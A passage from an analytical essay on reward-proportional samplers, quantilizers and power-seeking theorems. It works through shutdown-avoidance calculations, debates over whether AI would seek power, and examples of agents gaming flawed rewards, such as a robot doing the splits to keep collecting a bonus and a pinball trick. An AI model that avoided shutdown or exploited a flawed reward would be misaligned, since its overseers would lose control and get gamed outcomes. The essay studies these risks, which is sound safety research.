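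Even when written as a reward maximizer, the sampler doesn't behave like an ordinary one. Under expected reward alone, some policy that makes the same object every time is always among the best, so no fixed reward on finished objects can have the 25%, 25%, 50% policy as its only optimum. The entropy term can make that policy the unique optimum because the term depends on the policy's own probabilities. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) puts the entropy inside the reward, so the reward changes whenever the policy does. The formal power-seeking arguments assume a fixed utility, so they still don't cover the sampler.

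Every system maximizes something, since we can always invent a reward that is highest when the system does whatever it does. Calling a system a maximizer is therefore not very informative unless we know what it maximizes. Here the quantity is a natural one. Tiapkin and colleagues show that the value of a state s under the corrected reward is ln F(s), the logarithm of the flow through it. In a tree, that is the logarithm of the total reward still reachable from s, which explains why the sampler favors branches with many options.

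For a molecule generator this is harmless. An agent that moves around in a world can lose its options by dying.

### Agents whose only reward is entropy

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, tested the effect of entropy alone by giving simulated agents no external reward. In most experiments the agents maximized only the total entropy of their future choices, with later choices counting somewhat less. The researchers call this the maximum occupancy principle. The objective has no term for food or survival, but a dead agent can only stay dead, so its entropy is zero from then on, the lowest value the objective can take.

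In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, each with food in a corner. Every step used energy, and the agent died when it ran out. With plenty of energy, it wandered through all four rooms. When its energy ran low, its movements became much less random and it headed for the food. A random walker in the same rooms died before seeing much of them, and an agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source.

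In another experiment, the agent was a mouse, with a cat between it and the only food. The mouse learned to lure the cat around an obstacle and then run for the food, going clockwise about as often as counterclockwise. An agent that got a point for every step it stayed alive also circled the obstacle, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise. The entropy-driven mouse fled the cat when it had energy to spare and risked capture when it was close to starving.

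Survival is useful to these agents only because it allows more movement later. When the task was to keep a pole from tipping over, the agent rewarded for staying alive held it nearly upright, as far as possible from failure, while the entropy-driven agent swung it across most of the permitted range. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) similarly suggests that the agents look goal-directed because the value of long-term variety keeps them from maximizing randomness at each step.

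Maximizing randomness favors survival here because an agent that stays alive has more possible histories open to it. Suppose an agent has ten steps, and at each step it can make any of four moves or jump into a pit, which ends the run. Of the 1,398,101 possible histories, 1,048,576 never include a jump, and only one has a jump at the first step. An agent that maximizes the total entropy of its choices without discounting draws each history with equal probability, so it jumps at the first step less than once in a million runs and survives all ten steps 75% of the time. An agent that picks evenly among the five actions at each step jumps immediately 20% of the time and survives only 11% of the time.

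The first agent is a reward-proportional sampler. Every history has the same reward, so the agent draws every history equally often. It avoids the pit because in nearly all the histories available to it, it doesn't jump early.

The same thing can happen by accident. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) studied agents that received an entropy bonus on top of the reward for an ordinary task. One task was a chain of five positions. Each step lost the agent 0.05 in reward, and it could end the episode only by reaching the far end. At first the entropy bonus was about 0.14 per step, so the agent earned a net 0.09 for each step it stayed in the chain and nothing for finishing. With the bonus at a fixed weight, the agent hardly ever learned to finish. In another task, a two-legged robot was supposed to walk forward. Partway through training it did the splits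 on the ground and stayed there, which kept the episode running and let it continue collecting the bonus.

How strong this effect is, and even its direction, depends on details of the objective. With continuous actions entropy can be negative, and then an agent has a reason to end the episode early. Yu and colleagues largely fixed the problem by shifting the bonus so that it averaged zero, or by leaving future bonuses out when estimating how good an action is. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe another variant, which replaces the entropy with a penalty for diverging from a default policy that picks evenly among the available actions. With no other reward, the agent simply copies the default and becomes a random walker, even beside a pit. (Developers use penalties of this general form when they fine-tune language models, though there the default is an existing model and a reward pulls against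 it.)

All these worlds are simple, and the researchers decided which states would be terminal. More recent work shows the same effect in an agent that can't see everything. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, built a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. The agent had to visit a corner to find out whether it held food. It got no reward for eating, but it still kept track of where food was likely to be, and it switched between exploring and looking for food as its energy changed. These results rule out the idea that randomness by itself makes an agent indifferent to survival, though they don't show how a large AI system would behave.

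### Does a text builder have anything to survive?

One good reply from defenders of GFlowNets is that a system building a text or a graph isn't acting in a world. *GFlowNet Foundations* makes this distinction, noting that reinforcement learning grew out of the problem of an agent acting in an external environment it doesn't fully know. A GFlowNet's actions are steps in its own computation, such as adding a node to a graph. Their effects are known in advance, and none of them can destroy the network.

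The arithmetic of the pit still applies, but its consequences are trivial. Suppose a sampler writes texts of up to ten letters from a two-letter alphabet, and every text has a reward of 1. There are 2,047 possible texts, including the empty one. The sampler stops before writing anything only once in 2,047 tries, and about half of its texts reach the maximum length. A terminal state here is just a finished text, so avoiding terminal states only means tending to write longer texts. The designers can also remove this tendency by changing the reward. If each extra letter halves a text's reward, every length becomes equally likely, and the sampler produces the empty text once in 11 tries.

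This reply depends on the actions being internal steps, which the mathematics doesn't require. The same paper extends GFlowNets to environments with random outcomes and to rewards that arrive along the way. If the actions were a robot's movements and each finished object were a full history of those movements, jumping into a pit at the first step would again be one history among more than a million.

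## A choice between shutdown and survival

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating pellets and dies on touching a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduce the game to one choice with three final outcomes. The player can go left into a ghost, which ends the game, or go right and survive to finish at either a cherry or an apple. If we treat death as shutdown, we can use this small example to calculate exactly how a maximizer and a sampler differ.

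The maximizer and the sampler survive equally often when averaged over all the ways of assigning rewards to the three outcomes, but their survival rates can differ greatly for a particular reward function. If designers have made shutdown the best outcome, the maximizer shuts down and the sampler often doesn't.

### Why most rewards favor survival

The first theorem on this question covered only maximizers. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose final version appeared in 2021, consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

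POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from s onward. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shutdown state then has power 1/2, because the agent can only stay there and collect that state's reward. A state that lets the agent either stay or move permanently to one other state has power 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such rewards.

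These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues take a single reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states. All the reward functions this can produce make up its orbit. If the rewards in the Pac-Man example are 10, 5 and 0, the orbit has six members. Death has the highest reward in two of them, and a surviving outcome has it in the other four.

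Their theorem extends this count to much larger environments. Suppose an agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time and could settle permanently in any of several states. For each of these states, every orbit contains at least as many reward functions that make it best to settle elsewhere as reward functions that make it best to settle there. Shutdown is one such state, since an agent that is off stays off. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, without proving it, that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

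### Rules that respond when rewards are swapped

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent doesn't have to be a maximizer. What matters is that swapping the rewards can redirect its choice, a property they call retargetability. Let p(A | R) be the probability that the agent ends up in the set of outcomes A when its reward function is R. A rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a swap of rewards with this effect:

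if p(A | R) > p(B | R), then p(B | swapped R) > p(A | swapped R)

In the Pac-Man example, A contains only death and B contains the cherry and the apple. If a maximizer prefers death, swapping death's reward with the cherry's makes it prefer the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes it prefer the apple. If n swaps have this effect and always produce different reward functions, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions favor B as favor A. The proof matches each reward function that favors A with n others that favor B. The result also confirms the earlier paper's conjecture that a direction with 500 times as many options as another is the better choice under at least 500 times as many reward functions.

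Many rules pass this test. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for maximizers, for minimizers, which pick the worst outcome, and for several rules in between:

- Boltzmann choice, which gives each option a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is its utility and T is a temperature that controls how random the choice is;
- satisficing, which picks at random among all options that reach a threshold;
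- best-of-k, which draws k options at random and keeps the best;
- quantilizing, if the base distribution gives every option the same probability.

A more general theorem covers any rule whose probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities. Some forms of mild optimization therefore show the same tendency as maximization. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always picks death, whatever the rewards, because that rule isn't retargetable.

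The paper's list doesn't include reward-proportional sampling, but when all rewards are positive, it is the same as Boltzmann choice with T = 1 and utility ln R. The general theorem allows any real utilities, whereas a sampler needs non-negative rewards with at least one above zero. For Pac-Man, though, the conditions are easy to check directly. The sampler favors death only when death has more than half of the total reward. Swapping death's reward with the cherry's gives the cherry that majority, and swapping with the apple's gives the apple that majority. The two swaps always produce different reward functions, because two outcomes can't both have more than half. Swapping also keeps every reward non-negative. So in every orbit, at least twice as many reward functions make the sampler favor survival as make it favor death.

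### Every rule has the same average

The table shows how likely an agent following each rule is to survive when the rewards are 10, 5 and 0. Each column covers two of the six arrangements, because swapping the cherry and the apple doesn't change the probability of survival. Turner and Tadepalli give the figures for the maximizer, minimizer, Boltzmann chooser and satisficer. The remaining rows and the averages are new calculations.

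| Rule | Death has reward 0 | Death has reward 5 | Death has reward 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Minimizer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Boltzmann choice, T = 1 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 67% |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Best of two random draws | 89% | 67% | 44% | 67% |
| Reward-proportional sampler | 100% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
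| Uniformly random choice | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The sampler favors survival in four of the six arrangements, as does the maximizer. The satisficer favors it in two and is evenly split in the other four. This is consistent with the theorem because ties don't count for either side.

The averages are equal for a simple reason. Say that a rule treats outcomes alike if swapping two outcomes' rewards also swaps their probabilities. Such a rule picks the outcome with reward 10 with some probability p₁₀, wherever that reward happens to be, and likewise for p₅ and p₀. These three probabilities add up to 1. Across the six arrangements death has each reward twice, so its average probability is

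(2p₁₀ + 2p₅ + 2p₀) / 6 = 1/3

and survival's is 2/3. The proof never uses the way the rule turns rewards into probabilities. With N outcomes, one of which is shutdown, every such rule shuts down with an average probability of 1/N. A rule can have a different average only if it treats some outcomes differently from the start, as a quantilizer does when its base distribution makes shutdown common.

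Replacing a maximizer with a sampler therefore leaves the average probability of survival the same but makes it vary less from one reward function to another. In the table, the maximizer's probability of survival is either 0 or 1, while the sampler's ranges from 1/3 to 1. Someone who knew nothing about the reward would expect both to shut down equally often, but designers know something about the reward because they choose it.

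### When shutdown has the highest reward

Suppose the designers want the system to switch itself off, so they give a reward of 10 to shutdown and a reward of 1 to each of 99 outcomes in which it keeps running. The maximizer always shuts down, but the sampler does so with probability 10/109, or about 9.2%.

The designers can increase the reward for shutdown, but they have to increase it a lot:

| Reward for shutdown | Sampler shuts down |
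|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 891 | 90% |
| 9,801 | 99% |

The sampler shuts down with probability p when the reward for shutdown is 99 × p/(1 − p). Raising that probability from 99% to 99.9% takes about ten times the reward. The required reward also grows with the number of other outcomes. With a million of them, a 99% chance of shutdown would take a reward of 99 million.

Raising the reward exponent β to 4 also works, making the sampler shut down 99% of the time. But a higher exponent also amplifies mistakes in the reward, as it did for molecules. If one of the 99 other outcomes is mistakenly given a reward of 20, the maximizer never shuts down. The sampler's chance of shutting down falls from 99% to 5.9% with β = 4, but only from 9.2% to 7.8% with β = 1. With β = 1, the sampler responds weakly to differences in reward, so the mistake has little effect, but so does the designers'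 instruction to shut down.

As in the paperclip example, sampling does better when the reward only slightly favors the worrying option. If shutdown has a reward of 9 and the only alternative has a reward of 10, the maximizer never shuts down, while the sampler shuts down 47% of the time. How much sampling helps also depends on the number of alternatives. With 99 alternatives that each have a reward of 10, the sampler shuts down only 0.9% of the time.

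### Splitting an outcome into several

The number of alternatives depends partly on how the designers describe the world. If a robot can either shut down for a reward of 2 or stay on for a reward of 1, the sampler shuts down two thirds of the time. Now suppose the designers change neither the robot nor what they value, but also record which of ten rooms the robot ends up in if it stays on. Each room has a reward of 1, so shutdown has 2 of a total reward of 12, and the sampler shuts down only one sixth of the time. The maximizer shuts down under either description.

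The designers could give each room a reward of 0.1, which brings the probability of shutdown back to two thirds. But then they have to decide which outcomes belong together and how much total reward each group should get. GFlowNet training doesn't do this for them, because the backward policy divides reward only among routes to the same object, not among similar objects.

Splitting can also make shutdown more likely. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it.

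Thorstad uses this to pose a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If agents would tend to enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to fix. If instead a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and value them about equally, it would treat Dreamland much like a single shutdown state. In that case, we can infer little about whether the agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

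For a maximizer with a fixed reward function, the second answer is right, because adding copies of a state with the same reward doesn't raise the highest score it can get. A sampler does respond to the copies. If the designers replace the shutdown state with 1,000 sleeping states that each have a reward of 10, and leave the 99 alternatives at 1, the sampler sleeps 99% of the time. This is no easier than giving a single shutdown state a reward of 10,000. Either way, the designers have to know roughly how much total reward the alternatives have, which is feasible in a video game but much harder for a system acting in the world.

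It also matters whether the sampler chooses single actions or complete plans. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player can jump or go up, down, left or right. Suppose every action except going down is fatal at the start. Averaged over all arrangements of the actions' rewards, a rule that treats the five actions alike goes down only 20% of the time, so it usually dies. A rule that chooses among final screens usually survives, because a living player can reach far more of them. The two agents beside the pit in the last section differed in the same way. Turner and Tadepalli consider rules that can be retargeted only over single actions less worrying, but also less useful.

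### Do the theorems predict behavior?

The theorems count reward functions but don't show which one an AI is likely to have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, since designers try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad argues that we can learn very little from the count. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more arrangements of values that favor crime, but it hardly makes this person more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI trained to prefer shutdown over harming people doesn't have that preference merely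 by luck.

This objection limits what we can infer from the theorems about a sampler's reward function. It doesn't apply to the calculations with 100 outcomes, which take the reward function as given. For a sampler, the number of bad options does matter. If helping has a reward of 1 and each bad option has a reward of 0.001, the sampler does something bad 0.1% of the time when there is one bad option and half the time when there are a thousand. The number of bad options makes no difference only if each has a reward of exactly zero. A sampler can therefore have good values in Thorstad's sense, ranking helping far above every bad option, and still behave badly half the time.

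Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. In the theorems, power means being able to achieve many different goals, and an agent might want that ability to save the whales. The objection applies equally to samplers, since the 100-outcome example doesn't imply that any of the 99 ways of staying on would hurt anyone.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines what we could predict about Sia, a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow finds that Sia would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its desires, and toward having more choices later. There is no general bias toward survival or gaining resources, although having more choices later can coincide with survival in particular cases, such as Pac-Man. The biases are also weak. With n options, an option counts as favored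 if Sia would choose it more than one time in n. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

Sampling can remove at least one of these biases. Suppose Sia can have the cherry, the apple, or a coin flip between them. The coin flip's expected reward is halfway between the rewards for the two fruits, so a maximizer never prefers it to both. A sampler that weights each option by its expected reward chooses the coin flip a third of the time, whatever the fruits are worth.

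Tarsney defends part of the claim that Gallow and Thorstad attack. Tarsney also starts from ignorance about the agent's goals, and assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it. A maximizer is then more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second allows and more. Survival is such a position if an agent that stays on can always bring about whatever would have followed its shutdown by doing nothing.

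Most real choices involve trade-offs, and one can't always rank the options by power. Tarsney's proof uses two positions. With ten outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leave the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, valuing nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, prefers the first position, where it can be sure of a good outcome. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 instead of 1/9, so neither position is more powerful for both agents.

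The sampler doesn't have this problem in the example. Suppose it draws one of the twenty options, ten in each position, in proportion to expected reward. Within each position, each outcome's probabilities across the ten options add up to 1, so the total expected reward is the same in both positions. The sampler therefore chooses each position half the time, whether it is easy or hard to please. Tarsney's proofs compare the best option in each position, but a sampler's choice of position depends on the total. Neither the positive results nor this limit on them necessarily applies to a sampler.

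Tarsney answers the objection that the predictions are too weak to matter by saying that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

### What training actually produces

The theorems also assume that the rewards determine what the system does. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli cite an argument by Turner that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that pursues its reward. The reward changes the network during training, but the trained network may pursue something else in new situations. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, went further and rejected prominent counting arguments for the claim that training will produce deceptive AI. That essay is mainly about deception, but anyone who reads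 the power-seeking theorems as forecasts makes the same inference from the number of possibilities to their likelihood.

One reply is that the theorems might still apply to the goals a system acquires in training. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would train different goals into an agent, so changing the reward could redirect a capable agent toward outcomes that require power. They label this speculation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022, since updated) cites a 2023 experiment in which language models trained to maximize the reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. This suggests that reward training can increase power-seeking in those games, but it doesn't show that most rewards would do so, and the models weren't trained to sample in proportion to reward.

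Turner's objection applies differently to a GFlowNet, because a GFlowNet's training target specifies the probability of every output. If training succeeds, the reward does determine what the system produces, and the calculations with 100 outcomes apply, but they may not apply if training fails.

An agent can look cautious because it has failed to learn. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. No reward outside that room could get it to leave, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, whereas a better explorer can be retargeted toward the other rooms. The theorem also doesn't apply to a GFlowNet that has never discovered how to stay on. Such a GFlowNet might shut down reliably in tests, but stop doing so once better training brought it closer to its target distribution.

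## The quantilizer and its bound on harm

The rules in the survival table treated all outcomes alike before the rewards were known, so on average all the rules survived equally often. A quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution, a set of probabilities that somebody already has reason to trust, such as how likely a person is to choose each option. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Taylor also proved a limit on how much harm a quantilizer can do, which holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful.

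### How a quantilizer chooses

Each option x has a base probability b(x) and a utility U(x), which is the designers' score for it. The designers also pick a fraction q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer ranks the options from highest utility to lowest and goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to q. It then draws one of these options at random, in proportion to its base probability:

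π(x) = b(x) / q for options in the top fraction, and 0 for all others

If the last option only partly fits into the fraction, it gets whatever probability is left. With q = 1, the quantilizer matches the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it always picks the best option that the base could pick.

MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's work, has the example of an AI that is told to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. With invented numbers, its plans might look like this:

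| Plan | Gain | Base | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Buy well-known stocks | 2 | 35% | 50% | 0% |
| Find an undervalued company | 3 | 4.9999% | 49.999% | 99.99% |
| Cause a crash and bet on it | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

A maximizer always causes the crash. A sampler that uses only the gains causes it 99.4% of the time. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 nearly always finds an undervalued company. People sometimes do this, and it pays better than what they usually do.

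### Why the harm is limited

At q = 0.01, the crash is 100 times as likely as under the base. No option can gain more than that, because π(x) is never larger than b(x)/q. Now let c(x) be the harm that option x does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all options gives

Σ π(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(x)c(x)

So the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, or 100 times for q = 0.01. The proof works for any harm function, including one that the designers never thought of and that isn't reflected in the utility.

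To apply this to catastrophes, let c(x) be the probability that option x causes one. If a person choosing normally would cause a catastrophe once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000 actions. Over 1,000 actions the risk is at most 10%, compared with 0.1% for the person. Over 10,000 actions the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

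Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected utility with the same guarantee. Suppose a rule keeps expected harm within 1/q times the base's for every possible harm function. One such function puts all the harm on a single option a, which reduces the guarantee to π(a) ≤ b(a)/q. Since a could be any option, this cap applies to every option. A quantilizer gets the most utility under these caps because it gives the best option as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

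The result depends on the harm being unknown. Designers who knew about the crash could forbid it and use a maximizer for the remaining plans.

### The same bound for samplers

A quantilizer is a reward-proportional sampler that also weights each option by its base probability:

π(x) = b(x)R(x) / Z, where Z is now the sum of b(x)R(x) over all options

For a quantilizer, the reward R(x) is 1 if x is in the top fraction q of the base distribution and 0 otherwise. If only part of an option's probability falls within the top fraction, its reward is the share that does. Z is the average reward under the base distribution, so for a quantilizer it equals q.

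Taylor's proof extends to samplers with any other non-negative reward. This extension and the applications below are new calculations. Dividing both sides of the formula by b(x) shows that the sampler makes option x more likely by a factor of R(x)/Z. This can't exceed the highest reward divided by the average, so

expected harm ≤ (highest reward / average reward under the base) × expected harm under the base

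For a quantilizer, the factor is 1/q. For a sampler that weights the four trading plans by both base probability and gain, the average reward is 1.451, so the factor is 1,000/1.451, or about 689. This sampler causes the crash about once in 1,450 draws, far less often than 99.4% of the time, and the improvement is entirely due to the base distribution. But if the designers raise the reward exponent to 2, the probability of the crash rises to 29%.

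A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the options, so it doesn't matter how far the score overrates the worst one. If an error gave the crash a gain of a billion, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 would still cause it once in 10,000 draws, while the base-weighted sampler would cause it in 99.9% of draws. Capping the reward gives a sampler similar protection. If every gain above 3 is counted as 3, the factor falls to about 2 and the crash happens about once in 480,000 draws.

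A quantilizer with the same worst-case factor as the sampler (q = 1/689) also has a higher average gain on the trading plans, 3.69 compared with 2.38. But the sampler is safer if the harm is hidden in a plan with an ordinary reward, such as finding an undervalued company. It makes that plan only about twice as likely as it is under the base, while this quantilizer makes it 20 times as likely.

### Base distributions that nobody chose

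A plain GFlowNet has no b(x) in its target, so its implicit base distribution is uniform over all the objects it can build. In the earlier example, where a million molecules score 4 and a thousand score 8, the factor is 2 with a reward exponent of 1 and about 1,000 with an exponent of 20.

A factor of 2 keeps harm low only if the base is safe, and nobody has shown that choosing uniformly among all buildable objects is safe. If 99 of 100 outcomes keep a machine running, a uniform choice keeps it running 99% of the time, so the bound gives no protection against the machine staying on.

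A uniform base also depends on how the designers describe the options. Recording which of ten rooms the robot ended up in raised the base probability of staying on from 1/2 to 10/11, which made the sampler less likely to shut down. Recording the room doesn't change a base that measures how often people would leave the robot on.

Designers can give a GFlowNet an explicit base distribution b(x) by training it on the reward b(x)R(x), provided they can compute b(x). A sampler of theories already has a base distribution, the prior, because its reward is the prior times the likelihood. The average likelihood under the prior is the overall probability of the data, called the evidence, so the factor is the highest likelihood divided by the evidence.

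This factor can become very large. Suppose one theory has a prior probability of one in a million and correctly predicts every flip of a coin, while all the other theories treat the coin as fair. After 10 flips the factor is about 1,000, and the theory's posterior probability is 0.1%. After 20 flips the factor is about 512,000 and the posterior is 51%, and after 30 flips the posterior is 99.9%. A good learner has to allow such large changes, or no amount of data could make it accept a surprising theory. Any safety case for sampling theories therefore can't rest on the posterior staying close to the prior.

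### Shutdown with a trusted base

Turner and Tadepalli's survival theorem covers quantilizers only when the base distribution is uniform, because a different base distribution can break the symmetry the theorem depends on.

In the Pac-Man example, where death stands for shutdown, suppose the base picks shutdown 90% of the time and the cherry and the apple 5% each. The rewards are again 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order. These are the probabilities of survival:

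| Quantilizer | Shutdown has reward 0 | Shutdown has reward 5 | Shutdown has reward 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform base, q = 0.5 | 100% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% shutdown base, q = 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 90% shutdown base, q = 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

With the second quantilizer, shutdown is the most likely outcome in all six arrangements, so swapping the rewards can't redirect it toward survival. The third has the same base but a smaller q, and behaves just like a maximizer. In general, the probability of survival can't exceed the base's probability of survival divided by q. The base gives useful protection only if q is well above the base probability of the outcome the designers want to prevent.

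A base distribution can also favor self-preservation and acquiring resources. People avoid dying, save money and look for influence, so a model of human behavior might give a high probability to keeping a machine running or acquiring more computers. MIRI's argument that a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources applies only if the base distribution gives seizing resources a very low probability.

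### Where the guarantee gives out

The figure of 10% over 1,000 actions assumes that each catastrophe comes from a single action. Harm can also come from a combination of individually harmless actions. In Taylor's example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is a coin flip. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trades spelled out the code of a dangerous AI, the computer would launch it. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base, but the base would produce that exact sequence with a probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000. Separate quantilizers wouldn't coordinate their trades like this, but the example shows that limiting each action separately doesn't limit the harm from the whole sequence.

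The gap between the two kinds of limit grows quickly with the number of choices. Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games, higher numbers are better, and the base distribution is uniform. If the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8, both numbers will be above 0.875, which has a 1 in 64 chance under the base distribution. If it quantilizes the pair as a single choice with the same q, it draws from a set of pairs that has a 1 in 8 chance. For n separate choices, the worst-case factor is (1/q)^n, which is 10^2,000 for 1,000 choices at q = 0.01.

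One remedy is to quantilize once over complete plans, but then the designers need a base distribution over such plans that they trust. If the harm is a sum of penalties for being in particular states, the designers can instead limit how much more time the agent spends in each state than a trusted policy would, and the same proof bounds the total penalty. Finding the best policy under this limit takes polynomial time, so it isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

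The base distribution may also contain an action that creates a maximizer. Suppose that one person in a thousand, given the task, would write a powerful optimizer and let it do the work, and that this scores higher than any other action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do the same 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.001 would always do it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. This argument is weaker if people ordinarily hand difficult tasks to powerful AI agents.

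Another problem, which Taylor pointed out, is that ordinary actions may have very large effects in both directions. Suppose half of the base's options are worth 1,001 and half are worth −999. The base gains 1 on average because the benefits slightly outweigh the harm. But the theorem bounds only the harm, so a quantilizer whose score favors the bad half could lose 999 every time without violating the bound.

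### Choosing q

A small q gives a better score and a weaker guarantee. Suppose the crash in the trading example is overrated by 100,000, because it destroys other people's savings, and the other three gains are correct. Then the average true values are:

| q | Average gain | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| 0.4 | 2.13 | 1.88 |
| 0.1 | 2.51 | 1.51 |
| 0.01 | 3.10 | −6.90 |

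The best choice is q = 0.4, but the designers can find it only if they know how badly the score overrates the crash. The gain column, which they can see, keeps improving as q shrinks. This tempts them to push a little further each time, as the reward exponent does.

A quantilizer with a moderate q is easy to approximate, for example by drawing 10,000 options from the base and choosing at random among the best 100. But the number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/q, and a quantilizer can't reliably do anything that the base does less often than q. If a person would succeed at some task only once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion. With q that small, the bound guarantees nothing, even if the base causes a catastrophe only once in a million attempts. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than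 a practical design.

This limits quantilizers to tasks that people already do fairly well. An AI that performs as well as the best of a hundred human attempts would still be useful, but a designer who wants an AI to solve problems that no one has solved would have to give up most of the guarantee.

### When quantilizing beats imitation

Since imitation is the safest setting, a designer needs a reason to use anything else. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when such a reason exists. In this analysis, an action's true value is the explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, plus an implicit reward, which they left out. Human demonstrations serve as the base distribution, and their average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that people may forget to mention something, but they don't often get it badly wrong when they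 do the task themselves. Carey then asked which strategy has the highest true value in the worst case.

The answer depends on how large the implicit reward can be. If it can't exceed some number h, the quantilizer guarantees at least

average explicit reward − k/q − h(1 − q)/q

and the best guarantee comes from a quantilizer with some value of q. Taylor's result is the case h = 0, in which the explicit reward may overstate the true value but never understates it.

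If the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure maximization or pure imitation, and no quantilizer in between improves on it. If it has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation gives any guarantee.

Hidden benefits explain the difference. Suppose a delivery company scores its couriers on speed, and the slow ones are slow because they check on elderly customers. A quantilizer that copies the fastest 10% loses all the visits. The couriers' demonstrations may look harmless on average only because the visits outweigh some harm that the fast couriers do, in which case the quantilizer reproduces that harm without the visits to offset it.

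Carey's analysis also counts against the common method of adding imitation and reward into one score and choosing the action with the highest total. If actions vary continuously, this method picks a single action that the demonstrators had zero probability of choosing exactly, and the possible loss has no limit. Penalizing a language model for moving away from its starting distribution also trades reward against imitation, but the model's choices remain random.

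Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the reward was how far to the right it was. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel without falling, but the reward was how far it leaned forward. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over.
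- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's score, but the designers were assumed to dislike one trick. The maximizer used it, trapping the ball between two bumpers where it scored indefinitely.

The demonstrations were 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded human attempts. Carey's quantilizers learned to imitate only the attempts with the highest flawed reward.

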